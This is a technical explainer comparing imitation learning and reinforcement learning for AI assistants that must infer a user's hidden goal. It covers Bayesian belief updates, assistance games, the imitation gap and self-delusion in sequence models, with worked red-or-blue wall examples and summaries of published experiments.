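# Imitation learning versus reinforcement learning for building AI assistants that infer user intent

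## What does it mean for an assistant to infer a user's goal, and how is one trained?

An AI assistant infers intent when it works out what a user wants from what the user does, says and corrects, because the user has not spelled it out. The user's goal is what they want in this interaction, which they know and the assistant does not. For example, a user building a house in a computer game might ask for a wall without saying whether to use red or blue blocks. Another user might open a folder on the way to a file, and a program that offers shortcuts has to guess which subfolder they will open next. In both cases, the evidence fits several goals.

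Developers train such assistants in two main ways. Imitation learning fits a program to examples of behaviour, usually human, so that it does what the demonstrator would have done. Reinforcement learning (RL) has the program try actions and makes those that lead to a higher total score, the reward, more likely. Developers have long used both methods on tasks where the goal is known, such as driving a car or balancing a pole on a cart. A hidden goal complicates both methods, because the examples and the reward can depend on something the assistant cannot see.

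### How an action becomes evidence

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Write πᵁ(a | s, θ) for the probability that a user with goal θ takes action a in situation s. The assistant's history, h, is everything it has observed so far: the user's actions and messages, its own, and their results. Its belief, b(θ), is the probability it gives to each possible goal after seeing that history. Bayes' rule turns each new user action into a new belief:

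b_new(θ) = b_old(θ) · πᵁ(a | s, θ) / Z

Z is the sum of the numerator over all goals, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. A goal gains probability when users who have it are more likely than other users to do what this user just did.

Suppose 60% of users who ask for a wall want it red and the other 40% want it blue. One user asks for a wall and then picks up a red block. Suppose also that users who want red do this 80% of the time, while users who want blue do it 20% of the time, perhaps to clear some space. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for red and 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 for blue, so the assistant's estimate of the probability that this user wants red rises from 0.6 to 0.48/(0.48 + 0.08), or about 0.86.

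Some of a user's actions reveal nothing about their goal, and others reveal only a little. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a user and a robot who together build one of two block shapes, A or B. Both shapes start from a single block on the ground, so the user's first move does not change the robot's belief about the goal. Later, the user can place a block to the side or on top. If the goal is A, only the side is right. If it is B, both moves are equally good, and the robot assumes that the user picks between them at random. A block to the side therefore has probability 1 under A and 1/2 under B, so a robot that gave A probability b before the move gives it 2b/(1 + b) afterwards. A prior of 1/2 rises to 2/3, but a prior of 1/4 rises only to 0.4. In the second case the robot still considers B more likely, and a user who wants A has no move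 that would change this.

The limit comes from the assumption about the user. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac remove the limit by having the robot assume that people choose moves partly to inform their partner. Under this assumption, a user who wanted B would have put the block on top, because that move is wrong for A and so reveals B. A block placed to the side therefore suggests A. What the robot infers from an action depends on its user model, a program that predicts or simulates the user's actions for a given goal.

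The formula applies only to the user's actions. In the procedure from *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014), the belief doesn't change after the assistant's own moves. The procedure also needs a list of possible goals, which is easy to write for folders on a disk but impractical for everything a person might ask a chatbot. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to propose a few candidate goals in plain words and score how well each one fits the conversation. These scored goals replace the full belief. Using the probabilities that the language model gives to the user's words would be closer to the formula, but typos and text length often distort those numbers.

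### The assistance game

A belief does not settle what to do. For that, researchers use a model called the assistance game, in which user and assistant share one reward but only the user knows the goal it depends on. It has these parts:

- a set of states S, the situations the shared world can be in;
- two sets of actions, Aᵁ for the user and Aᴬ for the assistant;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, aᵁ, aᴬ), the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions;
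- a set of possible goals Θ, and a reward R(s, aᵁ, aᴬ; θ) that both players receive;
- a distribution P₀(s, θ) from which chance draws the starting state and the goal, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

The user sees θ and acts on it. The assistant's policy is πᴬ(a | h): it takes in the history and has no slot for θ. Together the two policies earn

J(πᵁ, πᴬ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᵁ, aₜᴬ; θ) ]

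where E is the average over everything that chance decides, the goal included. So the best assistant for a given user policy is the one that does best on average over the goals people actually have, each weighted by how common it is. It can do badly for a user with a rare goal and still be the best available.

The idea goes back to 2007, when Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, in a first version of *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, treated the user's goal as the hidden part of a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard mathematical model of acting without seeing the whole state. In 2010, Fern and Tadepalli named these problems "hidden-goal MDPs" in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*. The goals were things like the dish a person wants to cook or the folder a person wants to reach. In the 2014 version of the first paper, Fern and colleagues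 stress that the assistant's policy must depend on the whole history, since any earlier action may reveal the goal. They also let the assistant do nothing, which is often the best choice while the goal is unclear.

That model treats the user as part of the environment, with a fixed policy that need not be a good one. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the user a second player, who can choose actions in order to teach. In one of its examples, a person and a robot make office supplies. The person can make two items, and the robot can then make either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a paperclip at 0.51 and a staple at 0.49. Working alone, the person would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. A robot that takes this as a strong preference makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50.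 By making one of each, the person gives up 0.02 but shows the robot that the preference is weak. People who know that an assistant is watching therefore have a reason to act differently from people working alone, and an assistant that ignores this will misread them.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that the assistant does not need to keep the raw history, because at least one optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief. Choosing the assistant's best actions is still hard, even when every action has a predictable effect. Fern and colleagues showed that this problem is PSPACE-complete, which means it is at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

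The model applies to conversation with small changes. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include the messages exchanged so far in the state and treat asking a question as an action like any other. The reward is the value of the final result for the user's goal, minus the burden on the user of reading questions, writing answers and putting up with wrong attempts.

### Copying actions and raising a score

Since exact solutions are mostly out of reach, developers usually train a policy. The simplest form of imitation learning is behaviour cloning, supervised training to predict the demonstrator's next action. Given recorded demonstrations, it looks for the policy π with the smallest loss

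L(π) = −Σ log π(aₜ | hₜ)

where the sum runs over every step of every demonstration, aₜ is what the demonstrator did and hₜ is what the learner can see at that point. The loss is small when the policy gives high probability to the recorded actions. Reward appears nowhere in it. As Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, put the problem, the learner should perform about as well as the demonstrator on a reward that it never observes. Part of the appeal is practical, since showing someone how to do a task is often easier than writing down a reward for it, and the learner does not have to explore by trial and error.

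RL starts from the reward. Its objective is to find the policy with the largest expected total,

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where r(sₜ, aₜ) is the reward for one action. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat that earns 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of its target. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many episodes the switching that earns more becomes more frequent, until the heater comes on when the room is cold. Nobody ever shows it the right action. In an assistance game the same procedure applies with the shared reward R in place of r, and with an assistant policy that sees only the history.

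Inverse reinforcement learning is a hybrid of the two approaches that infers a reward from observed behaviour and then trains a policy on that reward. In *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) describe the difference between imitation learning and inverse reinforcement learning as learning "how" an expert solves a task versus "why" the expert acts that way. An assistant needs to use the inferred reward with some care. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot that learns from someone's morning routine that the person wants coffee should bring them coffee, not want it for itself.

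### Whose actions the assistant copies

Foster and colleagues' main guarantees for behaviour cloning assume that the learner's set of possible policies includes the demonstrator's policy. Whether this holds for an assistant depends on who the demonstrator is and what they could see.

Code completion models imitate the user. OpenAI trained Codex, the model behind early versions of the completion tool GitHub Copilot, on code from GitHub. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, treat such files as demonstrations by programmers solving their own tasks. Each programmer knew the goal, but the model sees only the code so far and learns to continue it as the programmer would. This can be useful when the next step is easy to predict, but the user's next action is not always the most helpful one for an assistant to take. If the user is laying the left end of a wall, a helper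 might do better to start on the right. Laidlaw and colleagues object to autocomplete for this reason, arguing that an assistant's actions should complement the user's, not just predict or replace them.

An assistant can also learn by copying a helper who knows the goal. For example, an expert builder who has seen the blueprint might lay blocks for the user, but the recording used for training omits the blueprint. The demonstrations are as good as help can be, but they come from a policy πᴱ(a | s, θ) that takes the goal θ as an input, which the assistant's policy lacks.

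The remaining possibility is to imitate a helper who knows no more about the user's goal than the assistant does. Such a helper has to work from the history alone, so the demonstrations can include waiting, asking, and changing course after a correction. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the usual first stage in turning a language model into an assistant, is imitation of this kind whenever the people who write the examples are answering someone else's request. It is behaviour cloning applied to an already trained model, using examples of good responses. Each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as an action, and the loss is the same next-token loss as in the model's original training. Developers usually leave the user's messages out of the loss, as Lambert explains, so that the model learns to produce the helper's responses and not to predict what users will type.

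InstructGPT, the OpenAI system that set the pattern for ChatGPT, was trained on this kind of data. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts, some of them submitted by customers. The contractors could not ask the customers questions. They were told to infer the intent behind each prompt as best they could, and to skip it if the task was very unclear. Skipping these prompts removes some of the cases in which a helper would most need to ask. But contractors wrote most of the prompts in the SFT data, about 11,300 compared with 1,400 from customers, and a contractor who answers their own prompt knows the goal behind it. A single SFT dataset can therefore mix answers from helpers who know the goal with answers from helpers who are guessing.

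### Where the reward comes from

In RL, the most direct method is to reveal the true goal during training, but only to the code that computes the reward. The designers draw a goal θ, let a person or a simulated user act on it, and score the result against θ, while the assistant's policy sees only the history. Laidlaw and colleagues did this in the building game Minecraft, where a correct block earned 1 point and an incorrect one lost 1. The assistant doesn't need the score after training, but this method requires someone to supply both the goals and a believable user to pursue them.

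With real customers no one has θ on file, and developers turn to people's judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their verdicts, and RL then trains the assistant on the reward model's scores. The usual reward model gives response y to prompt x a score r(x, y) and sets the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ at

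P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded comparisons. The assistant's policy π then maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where π₀ is the model at the start of RL and KL measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved away from it. The number β sets the price of moving, which discourages the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model.

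The reward r(x, y) has no input for the user's goal, so two users who type the same words but want different things get the same score for the same answer. Raters also have to guess the goal, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their labelers did not write the prompts they judged and could misread what the user intended. The labelers who produced the training data agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, but they could agree and still be wrong about the user. In standard RLHF, an episode is one prompt and one response, so a clarifying question about the user's goal gets its score before anyone has answered it.

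Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (Bhaskar, Ye and Chen, 2025) compares with RLHF, replaces the rater with an automatic check. Instead of a learned score, the reward comes from a rule that gives 1 if the answer matches a stored correct answer and 0 if not, or from a set of tests that a piece of code must pass. Flattery is unlikely to raise this reward, but someone has to write the check beforehand, and for an ambiguous request it rewards whichever interpretation that person had in mind. If the tests express what a particular user wants and the assistant cannot see them, they amount to a hidden θ, and Laidlaw and colleagues propose building a coding assistance game this way.

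Many everyday requests have no stored answer to check a response against. Bhaskar and colleagues found that small models trained on ordinary user prompts with a learned reward scored an average of 10 to 25 points higher on chat and creative writing tests than similar models trained for mathematical reasoning. The two groups were trained with different prompts as well as different rewards, so the gap cannot be attributed to the reward alone.

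Few assistants are trained with only one method. The published recipe for Tülu 3, an open model, uses about a million SFT examples, then about a million comparisons between responses, then RL on roughly ten thousand prompts whose answers can be checked automatically. Lambert describes newer recipes, current in 2026, that begin with shared SFT, train separate specialist models with more SFT and much more RL, and then merge their skills into one model. Because imitation and RL are often stages in training the same assistant, a habit learned in one stage can survive or disappear in the next.

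### A red wall or a blue one

We can test all of these methods on the wall example. The user has asked for a wall and given no other clue, and the assistant believes that θ, the colour the user wants, is red with probability 0.6 and blue with probability 0.4. To keep the arithmetic short, the wall is a single block. The assistant can place a red block, place a blue block, or first ask which colour the user wants. If asked, the user answers truthfully, and the assistant then places a block.

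| Assistant's action | Reward if the goal is red | Reward if the goal is blue |
|---|---|---|
| Place a red block | +1 | −1 |
| Place a blue block | −1 | +1 |
| Ask first | −0.1, plus the reward for the block that follows | −0.1, plus the reward for the block that follows |

In this version, a misplaced block stays where it is. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also study conversations in which the user can correct the assistant after it acts. A wrong attempt then also provides information, and when corrections are easy, asking beforehand often has no benefit.

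## What does an assistant learn by imitating people who already know the goal?

Suppose a developer records thousands of people who each know what colour of wall they want, deletes that preference from the recordings, and trains an assistant on them by behaviour cloning. Although every action in the data was right for the person who took it, the trained assistant picks the wrong colour 48% of the time and never asks which one the user wants. More data or a larger network would not fix this, because this behaviour minimises the training loss.

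### The average over possible goals

Take a single history h that turns up many times in the recordings. Of the people with this history, a share p(θ | h) had goal θ, and those people took action a with probability πᵁ(a | s, θ). Across all of them, action a follows h with frequency

q(a | h) = Σ_θ p(θ | h) · πᵁ(a | s, θ)

The assistant cannot tell these people apart. It has to use one set of action probabilities, π(a | h), for everyone with this history, and its average loss there is

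−Σₐ q(a | h) log π(a | h) = H(q) + KL(q ‖ π)

H(q) is the entropy of q, a measure of how varied the recorded actions are, and the assistant has no influence on it. KL(q ‖ π) measures how far the assistant's probabilities are from the recorded frequencies, and it is zero only when they match. With unlimited data, the loss is therefore smallest at

π(a | h) = Σ_θ p(θ | h) · πᵁ(a | s, θ)

This is the average of the demonstrators' policies, weighted by how likely each goal is given the history. An assistant with this policy behaves like someone who picks a goal at random, with probabilities that match their beliefs, and then acts as if they were sure of it. The same result holds for a helper who has seen the blueprint, with πᴱ in place of πᵁ. It also holds when the history includes the assistant's own past actions, although these can distort the weights.

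Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved a general version of this result. Their teacher sees the full state S of the world, while the student sees only a part of it, o = f(S). If μ is the distribution of states used in training, the student that imitates best has the policy

π(o) = E_μ[ π_teacher(S) | f(S) = o ]

The proof first groups the training states that look identical to the student. Within a group the student always outputs the same probabilities, so its loss depends only on the teacher's average behaviour in that group. Gibbs' inequality, the fact that KL is never negative, then shows that the student does best by matching this average. The proposition assumes that the student could represent any policy that depends only on o, so the averaging is not caused by a weak model.

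Weihs and colleagues use the term "imitation gap" for the mismatch between the teacher's policy and the student's, and also for the reward lost because of that mismatch. A user would notice the lost reward.

### What the imitator earns

In the wall example, 60% of users want red and 40% want blue. People who know which color they want place the right block every time, so an assistant that imitates them places red with probability 0.6 and blue with probability 0.4, whatever the current user wants. It matches the user's wish with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Since a match earns 1 and a mismatch loses 1, its average reward is 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04.

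| Policy | Matches the user's wish | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate people who know the goal | 52% | 0.04 |
| Always place red | 60% | 0.2 |
| Ask, then place the right block | 100% | 0.9 |
| Know the goal from the start | 100% | 1 |

The imitator does worse than an assistant that always places red. If the likelier colour has probability p, always choosing it earns 2p − 1 on average, and imitation earns the square of that. More evidence about the user narrows the difference. After the user picks up a red block and p rises to 0.86, the imitator earns about 0.51 and the assistant that always places red earns about 0.71. Asking still earns 0.9 and remains the best choice until p reaches 0.95.

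An assistant that imitates people who already know the goal never learns to ask about it. People who know what colour they want have no reason to ask, so the recordings contain no such questions. The imitator's probability of asking is a weighted average of the recorded people's probabilities under each goal, which are all zero, so it is zero too. For the same reason, the imitator doesn't learn other behaviour that only makes sense for someone who is unsure, such as waiting to see what the user does next.

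### Doors, corridors and a light switch

Imitation can lead to worse failures than a wrong colour. Weihs and colleagues built a game called Poisoned Doors to show that it can do worse than doing nothing. In the version with four doors, the first door has a reward of 1 behind it and is locked with a ten-digit code that is the same in every game. The other three doors are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random for each game, has a reward of 2 behind it, and the other two each carry a penalty of 2.

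A teacher who knows where the 2 is goes straight to it. The student sees three identical doors that the teacher opens equally often, so it learns to pick one at random, for an average reward of (2 − 2 − 2)/3 = −2/3. The best policy for a player who cannot see behind the doors is to learn the code and take the 1, which the teacher never does. Further training on reward may not fix this, because the student would first have to stop opening unlocked doors and then find the right code by chance among 59,049 possibilities, since each digit has three possible values.

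The lighthouse example has no traps, so the student only wastes time. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor that runs from −N to N. The goal is at one end, and the agent sees only the cells within distance i. A sensible agent picks a direction and keeps walking until it can see that end, then turns back if the goal is not there. The teacher knows where the goal is and walks straight to it, going left in half the games and right in the other half. The student averages these instructions, so it moves left or right with equal probability at every step until it can see an end.

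The number of wasted steps grows quickly with the length of the corridor. With N = 10 and i = 1, the sensible agent reaches the goal in 19 steps on average. The coin-flipping student needs about 91, and about 81 of those pass before it sees an end, because the time a random walk takes is proportional to the square of the distance. Each of the student's moves looks normal on its own, since the teacher would make the same move in half of the games, but the student constantly changes direction for no reason, which the teacher never does.

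This example assumes that the training states are spread evenly, so the student's earlier steps carry no information about the goal. Weihs and colleagues also trained students in a two-dimensional version, with teachers that could see different distances. Students came close to the best possible result when the teacher saw exactly as far as they did. Students did much worse when the teacher could see even slightly farther, although the largest gap in view did not always produce the worst student.

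A third set of tasks most closely resembles the problem of asking questions. The agent has to cross a maze in the dark, and one of its actions switches on the light. Like asking a question, this action gives the agent information but doesn't move it closer to the goal. The teacher knows the map and takes the shortest path whether the light is on or off, so its demonstrations pair black images with perfect moves and never include switching on the light. In the version where the maze contains lava and the light stays on once lit, agents trained only by imitation scored 0 out of a possible 1.

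### Why choosing the likeliest action helps only partly

Developers rarely use a trained model's probabilities unchanged. They can sample at a lower temperature τ, which means raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling, to make likely actions more likely. In the wall example, τ = 0.5 raises the probability of red from 60% to 69%, and τ = 0.1 raises it to 98%. As τ falls, the average reward rises from 0.04 towards 0.2, the reward for always placing red.

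If the assistant's probability of asking is zero, it stays zero at any temperature. A real model might give asking a small probability, perhaps because it saw some questions elsewhere in its training data, but a low temperature would make that probability even smaller. In Poisoned Doors, lowering the temperature doesn't improve the agent's average of −2/3, because the three unlocked doors are tied and always picking the same one gives the same average.

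*Transcendence* (2024) explains more generally when a low temperature helps. Lowering the temperature works like taking a majority vote among the demonstrators, which can cancel out their individual mistakes. It lets the imitator outperform every demonstrator only if always choosing the most likely action would do so. That can happen when the demonstrators are fallible and see what the imitator sees. But people who know the goal and place the right block every time make no mistakes to cancel, and they disagree because they want different things. A majority vote among them would choose what most of them want, which is wrong for everyone else.

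### Predicting the user is a different task from helping

Copying the user's next action, as autocomplete does, can fail even when the goal is obvious, because that action is not always the most helpful one for an assistant. If users always start a wall on the left, a perfect imitator will reach for the left position at the same time as the user, and one of them will waste a move.

Recordings of people working alone show what to do when nobody else is working, but a partner's best action depends on what the user is about to do. A good prediction of the user is valuable as an input to the partner's choice of action. Copying a helper who has seen the blueprint avoids this problem because the helper already takes the user into account, but the assistant still averages over possible goals.

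Laidlaw and colleagues trained a Minecraft assistant to predict a builder's actions without seeing the goal, then sampled from it at a low temperature as a counterpart to code completion. At that temperature, the assistant builds only when it is highly confident about the user's next action and otherwise does nothing. This makes it less likely to place wrong blocks, but it also limits its help to moves the user was about to make anyway.

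### How much the demonstrator's knowledge costs in practice

The examples so far are small and built to make imitation fail. In 2025, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues, in *To Distill or Decide?*, worked out a limit on how bad the damage can be. They considered an imitator that has learned the exact belief-weighted average. If the total reward lies between 0 and 1, its loss compared with the informed expert is at most

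2 · Σₜ E[ 1 − max_θ b_t(θ) ]

where b_t(θ) is the belief at step t, here over goals where Song and colleagues have hidden states in general. Each term is the probability that the most likely goal is wrong. With the wall rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the limit is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and the actual loss is 0.48. If the user's first few actions settle the goal, the later terms nearly vanish and the imitator does almost as well as the expert it copies. If nothing the user does reveals the goal, they never shrink.

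Song and colleagues tested this on simulated walking robots. The expert saw the robot's true state, while the learner saw only a few recent observations. When the robots moved predictably, an imitation method called DAgger, which asks the expert what to do in the situations the learner gets into, matched or beat RL on all three tasks and took less computing time. Plain behaviour cloning kept up on the easiest task but fell behind on the two harder ones. When the researchers added random noise to the robots' movements, the true state kept shifting and RL generally improved relative to DAgger. They also found that an expert trained with extra noise could be better to copy, even though its training no longer matched the test conditions.

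Walking, however, rarely requires an action taken only to gather information. Song and colleagues note that copying an informed expert is known to fail when such actions are needed, and they require a nearly certain belief, which excludes problems that depend on these actions. Responding to an ambiguous request with no further clues is one such problem.

In *Racing the Clock*, Meher, He and colleagues (2026) trained the same vision-language model to imitate each of two experts on a robot search task: finding objects such as chairs in unfamiliar homes within a fixed number of steps. One expert had the location of every object, while the other had to search using only a record of the rooms it had seen and information about what such rooms usually contain.

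| Steps allowed | Objects found by informed expert | By searching expert | By the informed expert's student | By the searching expert's student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 91.3% | 45.7% | 28.3% | 31.6% |
| 400 | 99.8% | 91.6% | 45.0% | 58.0% |
| 2,000 | 100% | 98.0% | 65.5% | 72.7% |

At every budget, the informed expert did better but its student did worse. Meher and colleagues suggest that the student may be averaging conflicting actions. From the same starting view, the informed expert turns left in one home and right in another, and the student cannot see why. They do not claim to have proved this, because the experts also planned in different ways. The students' estimates also have margins of about seven points either side, so the 13-point difference at 400 steps is more convincing than the 3-point difference at 150.

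Informed demonstrators can be worse teachers even when the learner sees everything they see. Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, had people steer a robot arm that inserts pegs into matching holes. Some people saw the hole, while the "blindfolded" group saw an image with the hole's shape masked out and had to feel their way in. The robot saw the full image whichever group it learned from. After training on two shapes, the robot that had copied sighted people inserted a new plus-shaped peg in 20% of attempts, and the one that had copied blindfolded people succeeded in every attempt. Since nothing was hidden from the robot, averaging cannot be the cause. The sighted people already knew the hole's shape, so their demonstrations never showed the robot how to recover from not knowing it.

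Something similar happens to language models that learn from answers written with the solution in view. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model answer maths problems with and without the correct solution in its prompt. On a set of 100 problems, answers written without help used words such as "wait", "maybe" and "check" about 180 times on average, compared with about 9 times when the model had the full solution.

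The researchers then fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct answers written unaided, and another on 800 correct answers written with the solution in view. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the original model scored 54.8, the first copy 51.0, and the second 20.2. The second copy had learned to write as if it had the solution in view, but it had no solution to work from on the test.

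This experiment is only an analogy for an assistant, because the hidden information was the solution to a problem, not a user's goal. The answers written with help were also about six times shorter, so some of the drop in performance may come from leaving out steps in the working rather than expressions of doubt. Still, the result shows that checking every example for correctness is not enough, and the wall recordings would pass the same check, since every block in them is the right one.

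### Imitate where the learner can, use reward elsewhere

One reply to all this is that imitation doesn't have to be all or nothing. In many situations the demonstrator's extra knowledge makes no difference to what they do, and copying them there is safe. Weihs and colleagues built a training method on this idea and called it ADVISOR, short for Adaptive Insubordination. For each state s, it mixes an imitation loss with an RL loss:

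w(s) · (imitation loss) + (1 − w(s)) · (RL loss)

To set the weight w(s), the method uses imitation alone to train an auxiliary policy that sees only what the student sees. If this policy gives the teacher's action high probability, the student evidently has enough information to copy the teacher, and w(s) is close to 1. Otherwise, the teacher is probably using something that the student cannot see, and the student learns from reward. The formula is w(s) = exp(−α·d), where d is the KL divergence between the teacher's action probabilities and the auxiliary policy's, and α controls how quickly w(s) falls as d grows.

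For a teacher who always takes one particular action, the weight on imitation is the probability that the auxiliary policy gives to that action, raised to the power α. In the wall example, with α = 4, this weight is 0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13 when the user wants red and 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.03 when the user wants blue. The assistant therefore learns mostly from reward, and asking earns the most reward. After a user who wants red has picked up a red block, the weight on imitation rises to a little over half.

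The results were strongest on the tasks the researchers had designed around the imitation gap. The table below gives scores from Weihs and colleagues. The mazes in it are the ones with a light that stays on. The maximum score is 1 in every column except Poisoned Doors, where entering the code every time scores 1.

| Training | Poisoned Doors | Dark maze with lava | Dark maze with walls |
|---|---|---|---|
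| Imitation only | −0.59 | 0 | 0.11 |
| RL only | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Imitation and RL, in sequence or in a fixed mix | −0.17 | 0 | 0.10 |
| ADVISOR | 1 | 0.80 | 0.45 |

RL alone failed in the lava maze as badly as imitation did, because an agent that explores at random steps into lava almost at once and dies before it finds any reward. A fixed mixture of the two also scored 0. ADVISOR could learn the way through the maze from the teacher and learn about the switch from reward.

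ADVISOR's advantage was smaller on more ordinary tasks. In a realistic indoor simulator, it reached a given location in 88% of attempts, compared with 79% for RL and 77% for imitation. When the task was to find a type of object, RL ended up slightly ahead, at 32% to ADVISOR's 30%, although ADVISOR had learned faster early on.

The method has two requirements that are hard to meet for an assistant. The standard version needs a teacher who can supply an action in any situation the student gets into. This is easy for a shortest-path program but a lot of work for a person, although Weihs and colleagues also describe a variant that uses recorded demonstrations. Both versions also need a reward that depends on the user's real goal, because without one the student has nothing to learn from where imitation is switched off. Weihs and colleagues tested the method mainly on navigation and say that work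 on language is still to be done.

The review *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) describes a newer, related method for language models that compares teacher and student at every token and has the student imitate the teacher only where the two roughly agree. Another approach is to change the teacher. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), teacher and student are the same model, but only the teacher sees the extra information. Training rewards the teacher for succeeding while staying close to what the student would do, which discourages actions that make sense only with the hidden information. Developers can't retrain human demonstrators this way, but they can sometimes withhold the goal from them.

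### When there is no reward to fall back on

Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024), in *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, tried to close the gap using demonstrations but no reward signal. In their main example, one door hides gold, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a reward of −100. The agent can listen first, for a reward of −1. The demonstrators know where the tiger is, so they never listen. An imitator opens a door at random and, ignoring discounting, averages −45. If listening always reveals the right door, an agent that listens once gets a total reward of 9.

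The method, BIG, has three steps. The first is Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a probability distribution over the rewards that would explain the demonstrations, given that the demonstrators knew something the agent does not. For example, people sometimes take a bad route because a better one is closed, and an observer who doesn't know about the closure would conclude that they like the bad route. In a small test of this kind, ignoring what the demonstrators knew led to the wrong rewards and a worse policy.

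The demonstrators never listened, so the recordings contain no evidence about the reward for listening. In the second step, the designer therefore has to estimate the reward for exploratory actions as a probability distribution. The third step computes the policy that earns the most reward on average, given that the agent starts out unsure and updates its belief as it acts. The resulting policy gathers information whenever doing so increases the expected total reward, even though no demonstrator did this.

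The results depended on the designer's estimate of how good or bad exploring was. When the estimated penalty for exploring was small, the agent listened more often and found the gold more reliably. It listened less when the estimated penalty was large. When the estimate rated exploring as highly as finding the gold, the agent listened forever and never opened a door. In a larger grid world, a range of moderate estimates produced behaviour close to that of an agent given hand-written rewards, while an agent without any estimate started by picking a door at random.

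Any method that learns only from recordings of people who know their colour would need this estimate, as BIG does. If the penalty for a question in the wall example were 0.85 instead of 0.1, asking would yield only 0.15, and the assistant should place red without asking. The recordings would be the same in both cases. The penalty can't be inferred from them, however many there are, so information about it has to come from a designer's judgement, a reward, or people who had to ask.

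BIG is also far from being able to train a practical assistant. Vuorio and colleagues gave the agent a list of situations in which it was allowed to explore and the correct rule for updating its beliefs, and they assumed that rewards follow a linear formula. In their model, the demonstrators all want the same thing, and the hidden part is how the world works. One can fit a user's private goal into this model by treating "the user got the right colour" as a state of the world that everyone wants to reach, with the hidden part being which block leads there. For open-ended requests, someone would still have to write down the possible goals and specify how much of a burden it is for the user to be asked about them.

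## Why can an imitating assistant mistake its own guesses for evidence about the user?

Suppose the wall now needs ten blocks instead of one, and the assistant has learned by behaviour cloning from people who knew which colour they wanted. Because it averages over their goals, it places a red first block with probability 0.6. In every recording, a wall that began with red belonged to someone who wanted red, so the assistant has learned to continue such walls in red. If its own first block is red, it places a second red block, then a third, as if it had found out what this user wants, although its only evidence is its own guess.

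*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls this error self-delusion. A model trained to predict sequences treats an action it sampled itself as if a person who knew the goal had chosen it. In terms of Bayes' rule, it multiplies its belief in each goal by the probability that a user with that goal would place red. That probability is 1 for users who want red and 0 for users who want blue, so the belief in red jumps from 0.6 to 1. If the recorded people placed the wrong colour 10% of the time, the belief rises to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.04), or about 0.93. The belief should stay at 0.6, because the assistant's choice did not depend on what this user wants. A trained network need not store these numbers anywhere, but it acts as if it held these beliefs.

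The mistake does no harm until the user reacts, because a one-colour wall built on a guess and a patchwork of separate guesses both match the user's wish 52% of the time on average. Suppose the user then picks up a blue block, which 80% of users who want blue do and 20% of users who want red. The assistant's belief in red should fall from 0.6 to 0.27. If it has counted its own red block as evidence, its belief falls only from 0.93 to 0.77, and it carries on in red. Each red block it places multiplies the odds on red by nine, while each blue block the user picks up divides them by four. After the assistant has placed three red blocks, the user would have to pick up blue six times before it considered blue more likely. If the recorded people never made mistakes, the assistant's belief in red is exactly 1 after its first red block, and no later evidence can lower it.

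### Conditioning and intervening

Ortega and colleagues explain the error with a game. One of two closed boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew.

This model predicts well when it watches the expert play. Before the expert moves, both boxes are equally likely to hold the prize, and once the expert opens box 1, the prize must be there. When the model plays the game itself, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that it will find the prize there, but half the time it finds the frog.

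In the records, the prize's location caused the choice, so the choice revealed the location. That link disappears when the model chooses. The notation do(a) marks the difference: a plain *a* is an action that someone observed, while do(a) is an action that someone set without regard to the hidden facts. Let o be whatever follows the action, such as the contents of the box or the user's reply. The two ways to update a belief are

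b(θ | a, o) ∝ b(θ) · πᴱ(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

b(θ | do(a), o) ∝ b(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

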